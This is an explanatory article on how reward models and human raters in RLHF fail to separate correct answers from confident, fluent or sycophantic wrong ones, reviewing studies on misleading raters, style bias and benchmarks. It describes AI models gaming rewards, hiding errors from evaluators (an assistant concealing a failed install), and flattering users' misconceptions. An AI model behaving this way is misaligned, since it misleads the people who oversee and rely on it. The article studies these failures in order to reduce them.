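# Can reward models tell truthful answers from convincing ones?

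## What does a reward model learn to score?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes in a question and an answer and returns a number that predicts how people would judge the answer. Chatbot developers use these numbers to train language models, the systems that write the answers. They gradually adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 and is now one of several stages in training a chatbot. For mathematics and code, developers can often have a program check the result and use that as the reward. Much of what people ask a chatbot can't be checked this way, so developers have to rely on a reward model's score instead.

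A reward model's score predicts a human judgement, which can be wrong. A rater comparing two answers may pick the wrong one because it sounds right, and the reward model learns from that choice just as it would from a correct one.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses two short poems about an optimistic goldfish to illustrate why developers turned to human judgement. Nobody can write down a formula for which poem is better, though most readers could choose one. "Who is the president of the United States?", by contrast, has a right answer that doesn't depend on human preferences. Many questions fall between these two cases because they have a right answer that the rater can't easily find.

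### From comparisons to a score

Lambert describes the standard recipe in three steps. First, developers take a model that can only continue a text and train it on sample dialogues until it reliably answers questions. Second, the model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, raters mark the one they prefer, and the developers fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal representation of the answer into a single number. Third, the language model (from here on "the policy", the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training) writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

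To get from choices to numbers, developers need an assumption about how the two relate. The most common one, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025), is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a score r and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r_B − r_A)).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. A lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 about 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 3 has no meaning on its own. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable, which training does by minimising −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected), averaged over all the comparisons.

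Suppose 100 raters compare two answers to a question about a long document. One answer is fluent and wrong, the other plain and right, and the raters see only the answers. Sixty choose the wrong one. Write Δ for the wrong answer's lead in score and p = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)) for the probability that the model assigns to choosing it. The total loss is then −60 ln p − 40 ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6, so

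Δ = ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41.

Training adjusts the reward model's win probabilities until they match the human win rates in the data. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the same procedure for image generators and related models. Here, people preferred the wrong answer 60% of the time, so a correctly fitted model scores it 0.41 higher.

Adding more raters of the same kind doesn't help. If they are independent, the standard error of Δ falls from about 0.20 with 100 raters to about 0.02 with 10,000, which only makes it more certain that the wrong answer leads by about 0.41. Changing what the raters know does help. If they see the document and 80 of 100 now choose the right answer, the fitted gap for the same two answers becomes ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 in the right answer's favour.

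In the example, each pair has its own gap, but a real reward model uses a single network to score every answer to every prompt. The network has to pick up features of the text that go along with winning. If fluent answers keep winning on questions that raters couldn't check, the model may well score fluent answers higher on other questions too. Lambert also notes that the answer marked "chosen" is often not correct, only clearer, safer or less wrong than the alternatives. A comparison can teach the model something useful even if every answer in it is wrong. According to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a high reward means that the majority of people think the response is good.

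### How training uses the score

Developers have several ways of putting the score to work. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the algorithm associated with early RLHF, makes an answer more probable when it scores better than a second network's estimate, and limits how far a single update can push. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does without the second network: it samples several answers to the same prompt and rates each one relative to the others. Best-of-n sampling leaves the policy as it is, draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. A KL penalty subtracts from the score an amount that grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from its starting point. (The penalty is standard in RLHF, but Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models have switched it off.)

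These methods can amplify a slim majority preference. The raters in the example chose the wrong answer 60 times out of 100, but best-of-n picks it every time when choosing between those two answers. GRPO divides the difference between each answer's score and the group average by the spread of scores in the group. In a group of just these two answers, it therefore reinforces the wrong one equally whether it outscores the right one by 0.41 or 4.1. A KL penalty can limit how far the policy moves, but it doesn't take into account which answer is true. With enough of this pressure, higher scores stop meaning better answers, which researchers call overoptimisation.

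### Correctness, approval, reward and honesty

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tests whether RLHF makes wrong answers more persuasive, and it separates three easily confused quantities, which are correctness, human approval and training reward. Correctness is whether the answer is right, ideally as judged by experts without a time limit. Human approval is whether an individual evaluator, usually in a hurry, accepts the answer. The training reward is the score that training increases. Approval stands in for correctness because experts are expensive, and the training reward stands in for approval because even ordinary raters cost too much to use throughout training. A reward model fitted to human choices therefore inherits the raters' weaknesses and adds some of its own.

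A program that sorts lists is correct if it works on every list. A rater might approve it after trying two short ones. A reward model might give it a high score because raters have tended to prefer tidy code with comments.

Honesty, unlike accuracy, depends on what the speaker believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures the two separately. It asks a model a question under a neutral prompt, to find out what the model "believes", and then under a prompt that pressures it to say something else. Honesty is measured by comparing the statement made under pressure with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the facts, so a model that sincerely states a false belief is honest but wrong. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, cautions that honesty has no workable definition where researchers have no insight into what a model assesses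 to be true. An ordinary reward model doesn't measure honesty, because it receives only the text and gives a mistake and a lie in the same words the same score.

The most useful single number for judging an evaluator is its false positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts as correct. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 right and 40 wrong, and the evaluator accepts 54 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones. Approval is 70%, and the false positive rate is 16/40, or 40%. After more training, the model still gets 60 right and the evaluator still accepts 54 of them, but it now accepts 26 of the wrong ones. The model is no more accurate, but approval has risen to 80%, which looks like progress, and the false positive rate has risen to 65%.

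Some outputs raise the training reward but would not fool anyone who looked at them. Wen and colleagues give two older examples: a boat in a video game that circled and hit the same target repeatedly to collect points, and a summariser whose barely readable summaries scored well on an automatic measure of word overlap. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare words because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. A convincing wrong answer is worse, because the person who should catch the error accepts it, given the evidence and time available. Wen and colleagues argue that such an answer is also harder to produce through training, because the policy gets feedback from the scorer and none from the people who evaluate it afterwards. That is reasonable, but a reward model learned from people who fall for rhetoric will tend to reward rhetoric, and then outputs that score well may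 also convince people.

### Missing information and missing skill

An evaluator may accept a wrong answer because they saw less than the policy did. The policy may have read a web page, a long file or the output of a command, while the evaluator sees only the reply. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) describes an assistant that tries to install graphics software and fails. If the log shows the error, the evaluator marks the attempt down. If the assistant has hidden the error message, the evaluator sees a clean log and can't tell whether the installation failed or was never attempted.

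To illustrate the effect on the score, suppose two installations both fail, but one run conceals the failure and leaves a clean log. Suppose also that an untouched system is worth 0 and a failed installation is worth −1, whether or not the error is visible. A rater who sees the clean log and thinks there is a 70% chance that the system is untouched will value that run at −0.3, and the run with the visible error at −1. With this gap of 0.7, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that about 67% of such raters will prefer the run that concealed its failure.

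Lang and colleagues assume a competent rater, who forms a belief about what happened from what is on the screen and then chooses by expected value, with some random noise. If raters saw everything, enough comparisons would overcome the noise and determine the true value of every run up to a constant, so the policy with the highest learned score would be the best one. When raters see only part of what happened, this is no longer guaranteed. Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same view, then even with unlimited comparison data the learned score favours the policy whose behaviour looks best to the rater. The exception they discuss is a rater who knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly about it, which they call unrealistic. Training could in principle correct for what the rater couldn't see, but this would require knowing what the rater believed,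 and in some cases even that would leave the true values undetermined.

The other possibility is that the evaluator has all the information needed to judge an answer but lacks the skill. They might read a proof, for example, and miss a gap in it. Wen and colleagues cite earlier findings that overloaded evaluators rely on shortcuts, overlook subtle errors, and approve flawed answers that are assertive, flattering or long.

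Real cases often mix missing information with limited understanding. Lang and colleagues recall an experiment in which evaluators misread the movement of a simulated robot hand, and it is debatable whether the footage showed too little or the evaluators understood too little of it. A time limit blurs the distinction further, since a document that nobody has time to read might as well be missing. The distinction makes little difference to the mathematics, because either way the rater's belief departs from the facts and the score follows the belief, but it matters a great deal for the remedy. In the example, showing raters the source moved the scores from favouring the wrong answer by 0.41 to favouring the right one by 1.39, but only because those raters could read the source and follow it. Showing documents from a patent dispute to raters who were not lawyers might change very little. They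 would need expertise, more time or some kind of help.

### Kinds of scorer

The scalar reward models discussed so far learn from comparisons and return one number per answer. Developers also use language models as judges. An LLM judge reads the question, one or more answers, and a set of instructions, then returns a grade or a verdict; a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. The instructions affect what the judge scores. One widely used prompt, which Lambert reproduces, instructs the judge to ignore the length and order of the answers and lists accuracy as one of six factors to consider, along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail.

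A rubric makes the instructions specific to the question. It lists criteria, often with weights, and a judge marks the answer against each. Lambert's example concerns a museum curator who asks for five obscure artefacts for an exhibition. Its ten criteria cover the number of artefacts, the spread of cultures and periods, the sense of mystery and the consistency of the formatting. One of them mentions accuracy, in the same breath as good organisation, and none tells the judge to check that the artefacts exist. (Rubrics can do better than that: another of his examples, for science questions, builds the criteria from a reference answer.)

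A verifier is trained directly on correctness. Developers label known right answers 1 and known wrong answers 0, then train a model to predict the label, so its output is a probability that the answer is correct. The usual version learns only from the final result, so faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right result counts as correct. Process reward models, a variant, learn from labels on the individual steps.

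The boundary between a verifier and a preference model is not firm. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) point out in *RewardBench 2*, a test set for reward models, that the rankings used to train a reward model can come from people, a known ground truth or another language model's judgements. The Bradley–Terry formula is the same in each case. Developers can therefore keep the same architecture and loss but train on pairs in which the "chosen" answer is the correct one, so that the model learns from correctness instead of taste. Trained on such pairs, the model in the 60/40 example would score the right answer higher, provided that whoever labelled the pairs knew which answer was right.

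## Can people tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one?

People are poor at telling which answers are correct. Members of the public who read a model's answer and its explanation do little better than guessing. Programmers who can search the web and run the code do better, but in one small study they missed about four wrong answers in ten.

None of the models in these studies were trained on feedback from the people who rated them, so the results are a useful baseline. The baseline is imperfect because many of the answers came from ChatGPT, which had already been through RLHF with other raters.

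### What a convincing wrong answer looks like

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tested 38 language models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with a single verified answer. Every problem had a clean version and one with an added passage, typically about 37 words, that looked relevant but didn't affect the solution. The passage cut accuracy by about 12 percentage points on average. When the prompt also asked for a full explanation, the models got 62.2% of the clean problems right and 49.1% of those with the passage.

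An LLM judge given the worked solution marked the reasoning as correct in 57.9% of responses to problems without the passage and 45.9% of responses to problems with it, so the passage reduced the accuracy of the reasoning about as much as that of the final answers. The presentation barely changed, and the models gave an explanation in 93.2% of responses without the passage and 92.4% with it. The final answer followed from the reasoning shown in 85.9% and 84.6% of responses, respectively.

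These averages combine right and wrong answers, but we can still work out the minimum share that were coherent and wrong. With the passage added, 84.6% of responses were coherent and only 49.1% were right, so at least 35.5% were both coherent and wrong, or about 70% of all wrong answers. Someone who only checked whether the conclusion followed from the working would have accepted these answers.

Models that reason by default scored higher overall, but the passage still lowered their scores by 11 points, compared with 14 for models with no reasoning mode. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. Asking again wouldn't have helped much either, because over five runs the final answers were on average about as stable with the passage as without it.

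Akimitsu concludes that catching such answers requires something outside the response, such as a verified answer key or an independent solver. That is plausible, but the experiment had no human raters, and an economist who worked through the derivation might well notice the irrelevant passage.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) asked two models how actor–critic, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, improves on an older one called REINFORCE. ChatGPT's answer was mostly right. A smaller model, which they had trained to imitate ChatGPT, used the same layout of overview, list of differences and summary, but they judged its answer completely inaccurate. Its list included the claim that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic. A reader who doesn't already know this has little reason to prefer one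 answer over the other.

### Lay raters with only the answer to go on

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge from the text alone whether a model's answer is right. They recruited US residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and showed each of them 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. Some participants saw multiple-choice exam questions answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, and others saw trivia questions answered by a small version of GPT-4o. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. Most had no specialist knowledge, and the trivia group was told not to look anything up. Judging by the pay, participants spent about a minute on each exam question and less on each trivia question.

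The main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a participant gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1. Participants averaged 0.59 to 0.60, while the models' internal probabilities for the same answers, which participants couldn't see, reached 0.75 to 0.78. The models therefore contained information about correctness that their explanations didn't convey to readers.

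In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered each question themselves after reading the model's answer. They went along with the model 82% of the time. Since the models were right on about half the questions overall, and on 39% of those where participants overruled them, it follows that participants kept roughly 86% of the right answers and 78% of the wrong ones. Overruling the model didn't help. The participants' replacements were right 33% of the time, less often than the answers they had discarded. (The 78% is not quite a false positive rate, because a participant with no idea still has to pick something, and the model's answer is a sensible guess.)

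A reward model trained on judgements like these would favour right answers only slightly. If raters comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question picked the right one 59% of the time, a Bradley–Terry model would score the right answer about 0.36 higher. A wrong answer could close that gap with other qualities raters like, such as tone or length.

### Time, sources and expertise

The obvious remedy is to give raters more time, sources or expertise. Two of these studies let raters look things up, but none varied any of these factors while keeping the answers the same, so it's hard to say how much each one contributes.

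Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked crowdworkers, people paid to do short online tasks, to mark errors in news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides written by five language models. The researchers told them to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully checked a subset of 300 answers and used their own marks as an estimate of the truth. The crowdworkers marked factual errors in 4.3% of ordinary answers, while the researchers found them in 20.3%. Even if all the crowdworkers' marks were right, they missed nearly four-fifths of the answers with factual errors.

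The crowdworkers were allowed to search, but they may not have done so. They earned £0.60 for checking a pair of answers, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which suggests that a pair took them less than three minutes. In that time they had to read the prompt and both answers and look for seven kinds of error. Hosking and colleagues also used the most common of several workers' marks, so an error that only one worker caught could go uncounted.

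The crowdworkers seem to have been partly marking their general impression of an answer. In an earlier experiment, Hosking and colleagues sometimes slipped in an answer to a different prompt. The instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request, yet crowdworkers marked these misplaced answers as less factual. A separate group gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they liked. Refusing to answer lowered that score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Scores followed the errors more closely when the same people had to check for errors before scoring, so adding that step is an easy way to improve ratings.

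Programmers judging code have an advantage over most raters because they can run it, but the 12 in *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) still failed to identify wrong answers 39% of the time. They were mostly students, and all had three to eight years of experience. Each compared ChatGPT's answers (from GPT-3.5) with accepted human answers from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. They had 20 minutes, enough for about five questions on average. They could search the web, read documentation and run code, but couldn't visit Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT. All of them tested code from at least one answer.

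Some of the missed errors may have been minor, because Kabir and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained any factual, conceptual, coding or terminological error. But participants had an accepted human answer beside each ChatGPT answer, which should have made errors easier to find. They also correctly guessed which answer was ChatGPT's about 81% of the time, so they usually weren't mistaking it for an experienced programmer's. They missed errors mainly when checking took effort, for instance when they would have had to run the code in a full development environment or read long documentation. Seven of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT's logical, thorough and readable explanations had persuaded them.

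Six participants blamed their own lack of expertise. A test found no significant link between familiarity with a topic and overlooking a wrong answer, but with 12 people, eight questions and self-reported familiarity, it could easily have missed a large effect. Expertise probably does help, since someone who knows REINFORCE can quickly dismiss the answer about critics. The difference between the crowdworkers and the researchers in Hosking and colleagues' work supports this, although the researchers presumably also spent longer and cared more about the result.

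These results don't show how well professional annotators would do. A developer could hire economists to grade economics answers, give them an hour per answer, and supply search tools or a second model's critique. Hosking and colleagues suggest that trained annotators with better incentives would reduce the problem, which seems likely, but they didn't test it. The error rates are also for models from 2022 to 2024. Newer models make fewer mistakes on questions like these, but the remaining mistakes could be harder to find. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that more sophisticated outputs are harder for users to verify. If so, a newer model could be wrong less often while raters accept a larger share of its wrong answers.

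### Confident wording and longer explanations

The evidence on wording and length is stronger because researchers varied both on purpose. Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. The last column below assumes, in the crowdworkers' favour, that every error they marked was real.

| Style of answer | Crowdworkers found factual errors in | Researchers found factual errors in | Share of errors missed, at least |
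| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |

The researchers found the most errors in the assertive answers, where the crowdworkers found the fewest. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is two or three answers and may be chance. They also knew what they were testing. The instructions changed more than the tone, since the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong. Still, the crowdworkers marked errors more than two-thirds less often in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones, while the researchers found more, so a real drop in errors is unlikely to explain the crowdworkers' result.

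Technical language didn't have the same effect as a confident tone. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 5.1% of answers written in simple words and 4.4% of those in technical language, and the researchers also found fewer errors in the technical ones. People seem to have been influenced more by how confident an answer sounded than by how technical it was.

Steyvers and colleagues ran a cleaner test of wording by keeping the model's answer fixed and changing only the explanation. Each explanation opened by stating that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure. The rest was long (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or missing, which left only the answer and the statement of confidence. Participants were more confident in an answer when the wording was more confident. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer, even though length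 didn't help them tell which answers were right. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical evidence moderately favoured no difference.

Raters' trust in wording can also help them if the wording reflects the model's internal confidence. Steyvers and colleagues simulated a model that sounds unsure when its internal probability is low and sure when it is high, by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match. In those ratings, participants were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' actual accuracy. Yona and colleagues recommend this kind of hedging for models in general, and say that an error with an honest warning is less harmful than a confident one.

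Hedging can only help so much, because a model can be confident and wrong. In the studies that Yona and colleagues review, internal confidence signals typically separate right from wrong factual answers with an AUC of 0.70 to 0.85. Hedging also didn't help participants in the simulation answer more exam questions correctly, probably because someone who learns that the model is unsure about option B still doesn't know which of the other options is right. Someone labelling answers, though, mostly needs to know when to doubt them. Raters who trust a confident tone reward a policy in training for adopting one, whether or not it is justified.

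Overall ratings show the same bias towards style. Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly raters scored it. They note that the causation could run either way, since a good answer may seem more assertive. Raters also preferred longer answers, up to the point where the text became repetitive.

The imitation models of Gudibande and colleagues show how much style can raise people's opinion of an answer. The researchers trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers to a wide range of requests. Then 71 crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which was which. The researchers had removed coding prompts because they didn't think crowdworkers could review them reliably. For about 70% of the prompts,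 the crowdworkers judged the imitation at least as good as ChatGPT's answer.

The training mostly changed how the models presented their answers. When ChatGPT wrote a list, an open model also did so 13% of the time before the training and 81% afterwards. GPT-4 judged 57% of the model's answers to have an authoritative tone before the training and 98% afterwards. But on Natural Questions, a standard test of factual knowledge, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15, while ChatGPT scored 31.

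The crowdworkers were asked only which answer they preferred, and they saw different questions from those in Natural Questions, so nobody knows how many wrong answers they approved. They may have had good reasons for their choices, since the imitation models followed instructions much better than their base models. But the ratings were a badly misleading measure of factual knowledge. Gudibande and colleagues also had GPT-4 compare the answers, and its ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', with only a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT.

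## Can reward models tell them apart on fixed tests?

On fixed tests, the best reward models pick the right answer much more often than chance. They have improved a lot on mathematics and code since 2024, but much less on factual questions in ordinary chat. They can also pick the right answer without detecting what is wrong with the other one.

A fixed test consists of questions with answers that the testers have already marked right or wrong. In a pairwise test, the scorer rates one right and one wrong answer to the same question and passes if the right one gets the higher score. Accuracy is the share of pairs it passes, and random scoring would give 50%. Only the order matters, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 3.

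Some newer tests set one right answer against three wrong ones, and the right answer has to beat all three. Random scores pass only 25% of the time, which makes results hard to compare with those from tests that use pairs. If a scorer passes 80% of the four-answer questions, at least one wrong answer beats the right one in the other 20%. The scorer's accuracy on individual pairs is then between 80%, if all three wrong answers win each time, and 93%, if only one does.

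The wrong answers in a fixed test never change, but a policy in training keeps producing new ones. The number that get high rewards depends partly on how many the policy produces.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) studied sycophancy, which means seeking a person's approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a mistaken belief. They found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%.

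To see whether human feedback might be a cause, they examined 15,000 comparisons from a dataset Anthropic had collected to train reward models. They had GPT-4 mark how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, then used a statistical model to estimate how each feature affected raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest influences, though no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

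They then built a direct test from 266 misconceptions, sorted into eight levels of difficulty by the probability Claude 2 gave each one of being true. The easiest level includes the claim that 5G caused the coronavirus, and the hardest includes the claim that the sun looks yellow from space. In each prompt, a user states the misconception and asks for the assistant's opinion. The possible replies were a bare correction ("That seems wrong to me"), a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic argument for the misconception. To make the sycophantic replies convincing, they told a model to deceive subtly, generated 4,096 versions of each reply and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They didn't do this for the explained corrections.

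The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the bare correction for 95% of the misconceptions. That isn't very surprising, since a bare correction tells the user almost nothing. When the correction came with an explanation, the reward model usually scored it above the sycophantic reply, but at the hardest level the sycophantic reply still scored higher for 15 of 33 misconceptions (45%).

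People showed a similar pattern. Five crowdworkers compared each sycophantic reply with the explained correction, without looking anything up. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The false arguments sometimes persuaded them even though they hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves and so had less reason to want agreement.

The hardest level has only 33 misconceptions, and some are debatable, such as the claim that vegan diets can prevent chronic disease. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the misconceptions in their dataset may be true. Claude 2 gave 84% of them less than a 5% chance of being true. It was less sure about the other 43 or so, which by construction include all 33 at the hardest level. The reward model may have failed at that level partly because it lacked the facts, and not only because it rewarded agreement.

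Sharma and colleagues also tried best-of-n. They sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception from a model instructed to be sycophantic, and had the Claude 2 reward model choose one. At the hardest level, it chose a sycophantic reply for 75% of the misconceptions. A perfect scorer, which always chose a truthful reply if there was one, would have chosen a sycophantic reply for about 25%. So a truthful reply was available for about 75%, and the reward model chose one in only about a third of those cases. This is a severe test, because there may have been only a few truthful replies among thousands of persuasive false ones, and the reward model fails if any false reply scores higher than all the truthful ones.

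Averaged over all the misconceptions, choosing replies with the reward model still gave fewer sycophantic ones than not choosing. The number fell further when the researchers put a request for truthful answers at the start of the dialogue that the reward model read. The reward model could therefore recognise the truth somewhat better than it did by default. When Anthropic trained Claude 2 with reinforcement learning, some forms of sycophancy increased, although the model was already sycophantic before that stage.

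### Subtle errors in a better style

Many early tests took the right answer from a strong model and the wrong one from a weak model, so a scorer could do well just by recognising the strong model's style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *RM-Bench*, avoided this by using GPT-4o to write both answers in almost every case. For chat questions, they had it insert factual errors into right answers, and human annotators checked the results. For mathematics and code, they sampled several answers and used answer keys and test programs to find a right one and a wrong one. (A fourth part, on safety, tests whether the scorer prefers refusals to harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones, which has little to do with truth.)

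One example asks what happened to Schrödinger's cat. A reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence answer about quantum superposition and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it wrong. It gave 4.66 to the wrong sentence with a clause added about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, so best-of-n would choose that answer.

To measure this effect, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o produce every answer in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting such as headings and lists. They then compared each version of the right answer with each version of the wrong one. On the chat questions, a reward model called FsfairX-LLaMA3 preferred the right answer in the following shares of cases:

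| | Wrong answer is short | Wrong answer is long | Wrong answer is long and formatted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer is short | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Right answer is long | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Right answer is long and formatted | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

Liu and colleagues call the average of the three cells below the diagonal Easy accuracy, because the right answer there also has the favoured style. Normal accuracy is the average along the diagonal, where the two answers' styles match, and Hard accuracy is the average of the three cells above it, where the wrong answer has the favoured style. This reward model averages about 93% on Easy, 72% on Normal and 19% on Hard. A scorer that used only style would get 100%, 50% and 0%.

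A Hard accuracy below 50% therefore means that style outweighed correctness more often than not, not that the scorer is worse than chance at recognizing correct answers. The test is also quite demanding in chat, where the short right answers average about 40 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and the long plain wrong ones about 400. Plenty of people would find a detailed page with one mistake more useful than a correct sentence, but a reward model that scores answers this way will train a policy to write detailed pages with mistakes.

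The best-known result from RM-Bench is 46.6%, which the abstract gives as the average performance of state-of-the-art models under style bias, but in the results table it is the Hard accuracy of one model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. That model had the highest overall accuracy of the nearly 40 tested, at 70.1%, but not the highest Hard accuracy. Nvidia's much larger Nemotron-340B-Reward, for example, got 56.1% on Hard.

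*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.1% on RM-Bench for a judge that writes out its reasons, which the team built from one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models. That score is an average over the four subject areas, so it should be compared with the Skywork model's 70.1% in the same table, not with 46.6%.

| | Skywork reward model (2024) | Qwen3-based judge (2026) |
| --- | --- | --- |
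| Chat | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| Mathematics | 60.6% | 95.5% |
| Code | 54.5% | 84.4% |
| Safety | 95.7% | 93.6% |
| Overall | 70.1% | 87.1% |

The overall figure is also the average of Easy, Normal and Hard accuracy, so it sets a minimum for the new judge's Hard accuracy. Even if the judge got 100% on both Easy and Normal, its Hard accuracy would have to be at least 3 × 87.1 − 200 = 61.3%. Scorers have therefore become better at resisting style, but in chat the same calculation gives a minimum of only 25%, which rules out very little.

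The improvement in chat is also small, at about 5 points, compared with 35 in mathematics and 30 in code. This is probably because a judge that reasons can solve a maths problem and compare the results, but it can't work out a date it doesn't know. The highest chat score in the table, from another judge, is 80.4%.

The results on JudgeBench, another set of answer pairs with harder questions, are broadly similar. The Qwen3-based judge scored 95.2% on code and 89.8% on reasoning, but 73.4% on knowledge. GPT-4o had scored only 50.6% on knowledge, about the same as guessing. But GRAM-R², a judge trained on more than a million additional examples, scored 90.9% on knowledge.

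### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2, a test set from Malik and colleagues, gives one right answer and three wrong ones for each question. Its Factuality part has 475 questions that people had asked chatbots. Some of the answers are ordinary model outputs, and others come from models told to make subtle factual errors. Two language models judged each answer separately, and Malik and colleagues kept only those on which the two models agreed.

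In Malik and colleagues' results from June 2025, GPT-4.1 scored highest on Factuality with 82.9%, just ahead of Claude Opus 4 with 82.7%. The best conventional reward model, which they had trained from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, got 81.3%. General ability did not predict these scores well. An 8-billion-parameter reward model got 74.3%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 65.3% and GPT-4o got 56.8%.

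More recent judges probably do better. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report an overall RewardBench 2 score of 83.4% for GPT-5, compared with a highest overall score of 77.2% in the 2025 results. However, they also report 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 67.7% in the 2025 results, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. They don't report a separate score for Factuality.

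The way Malik and colleagues labelled the answers probably makes the Factuality test easier than it should be. They used two models as labellers and dropped any answer on which the two disagreed. A wrong answer was therefore left out if one model judged it correct, and labelled right if both did. As a result, the answers labelled wrong don't include the most convincing wrong answers, and a scorer that makes the same mistakes as the labellers gets credit for them.

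A high score also doesn't guarantee good training results. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model could do badly in RLHF if it came from a different model family than the policy.

### Right verdicts for bad reasons

With only two options, a judge that can't find the error will still be right about half the time, or more often if good answers also tend to look better. Two groups in 2026 therefore examined the reasons judges give. Both used HelpSteer3, a collection of comparisons in which human annotators explained their preferences.

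Wang, Liu and colleagues measured what they call rationale consistency, the share of the annotators' reasons that a judge also gives. They used GPT-5 to split the annotators' explanations for 1,000 comparisons into separate points, about four per comparison. Each judge then listed its five main reasons, and another language model compared these with the annotators' reasons, giving partial credit for partial matches and none for vague remarks. The best of the 19 models they tested gave only about 40% of the annotators' reasons. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the preferred answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower.

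For example, a user wanted advertisements for something called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The annotators preferred the second response because the first left out the name, used hashtags and went over the limit, although they noted that the second had dropped the idea of playing in advance. o3 made three of these four points. o3-mini made none of them but still chose the second response, partly because it had emoji and a heading saying that the ads were under 100 characters. o3-mini apparently accepted that claim without checking it, so a response that made the same claim falsely might well have won too.

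Training can make this worse. When Wang, Liu and colleagues trained a judge only to give the right verdict, its rationale consistency fell from 0.25 to 0.21. The share of its reasons in which it praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. When they rewarded good reasons as well as the right verdict, consistency rose to 0.37. That judge's accuracy on JudgeBench was 82.0%, compared with 75.7% for the judge trained only on verdicts.

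They call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", but the term usually refers to a model hiding its goals, which isn't needed to explain this result. The 40% figure is also hard to interpret without knowing how well one annotator's reasons would match another's. A judge might find a real error that the annotators missed and get no credit for it. Comparing o3 with o3-mini is more informative than either score alone, because both models were graded against the same list of human reasons.

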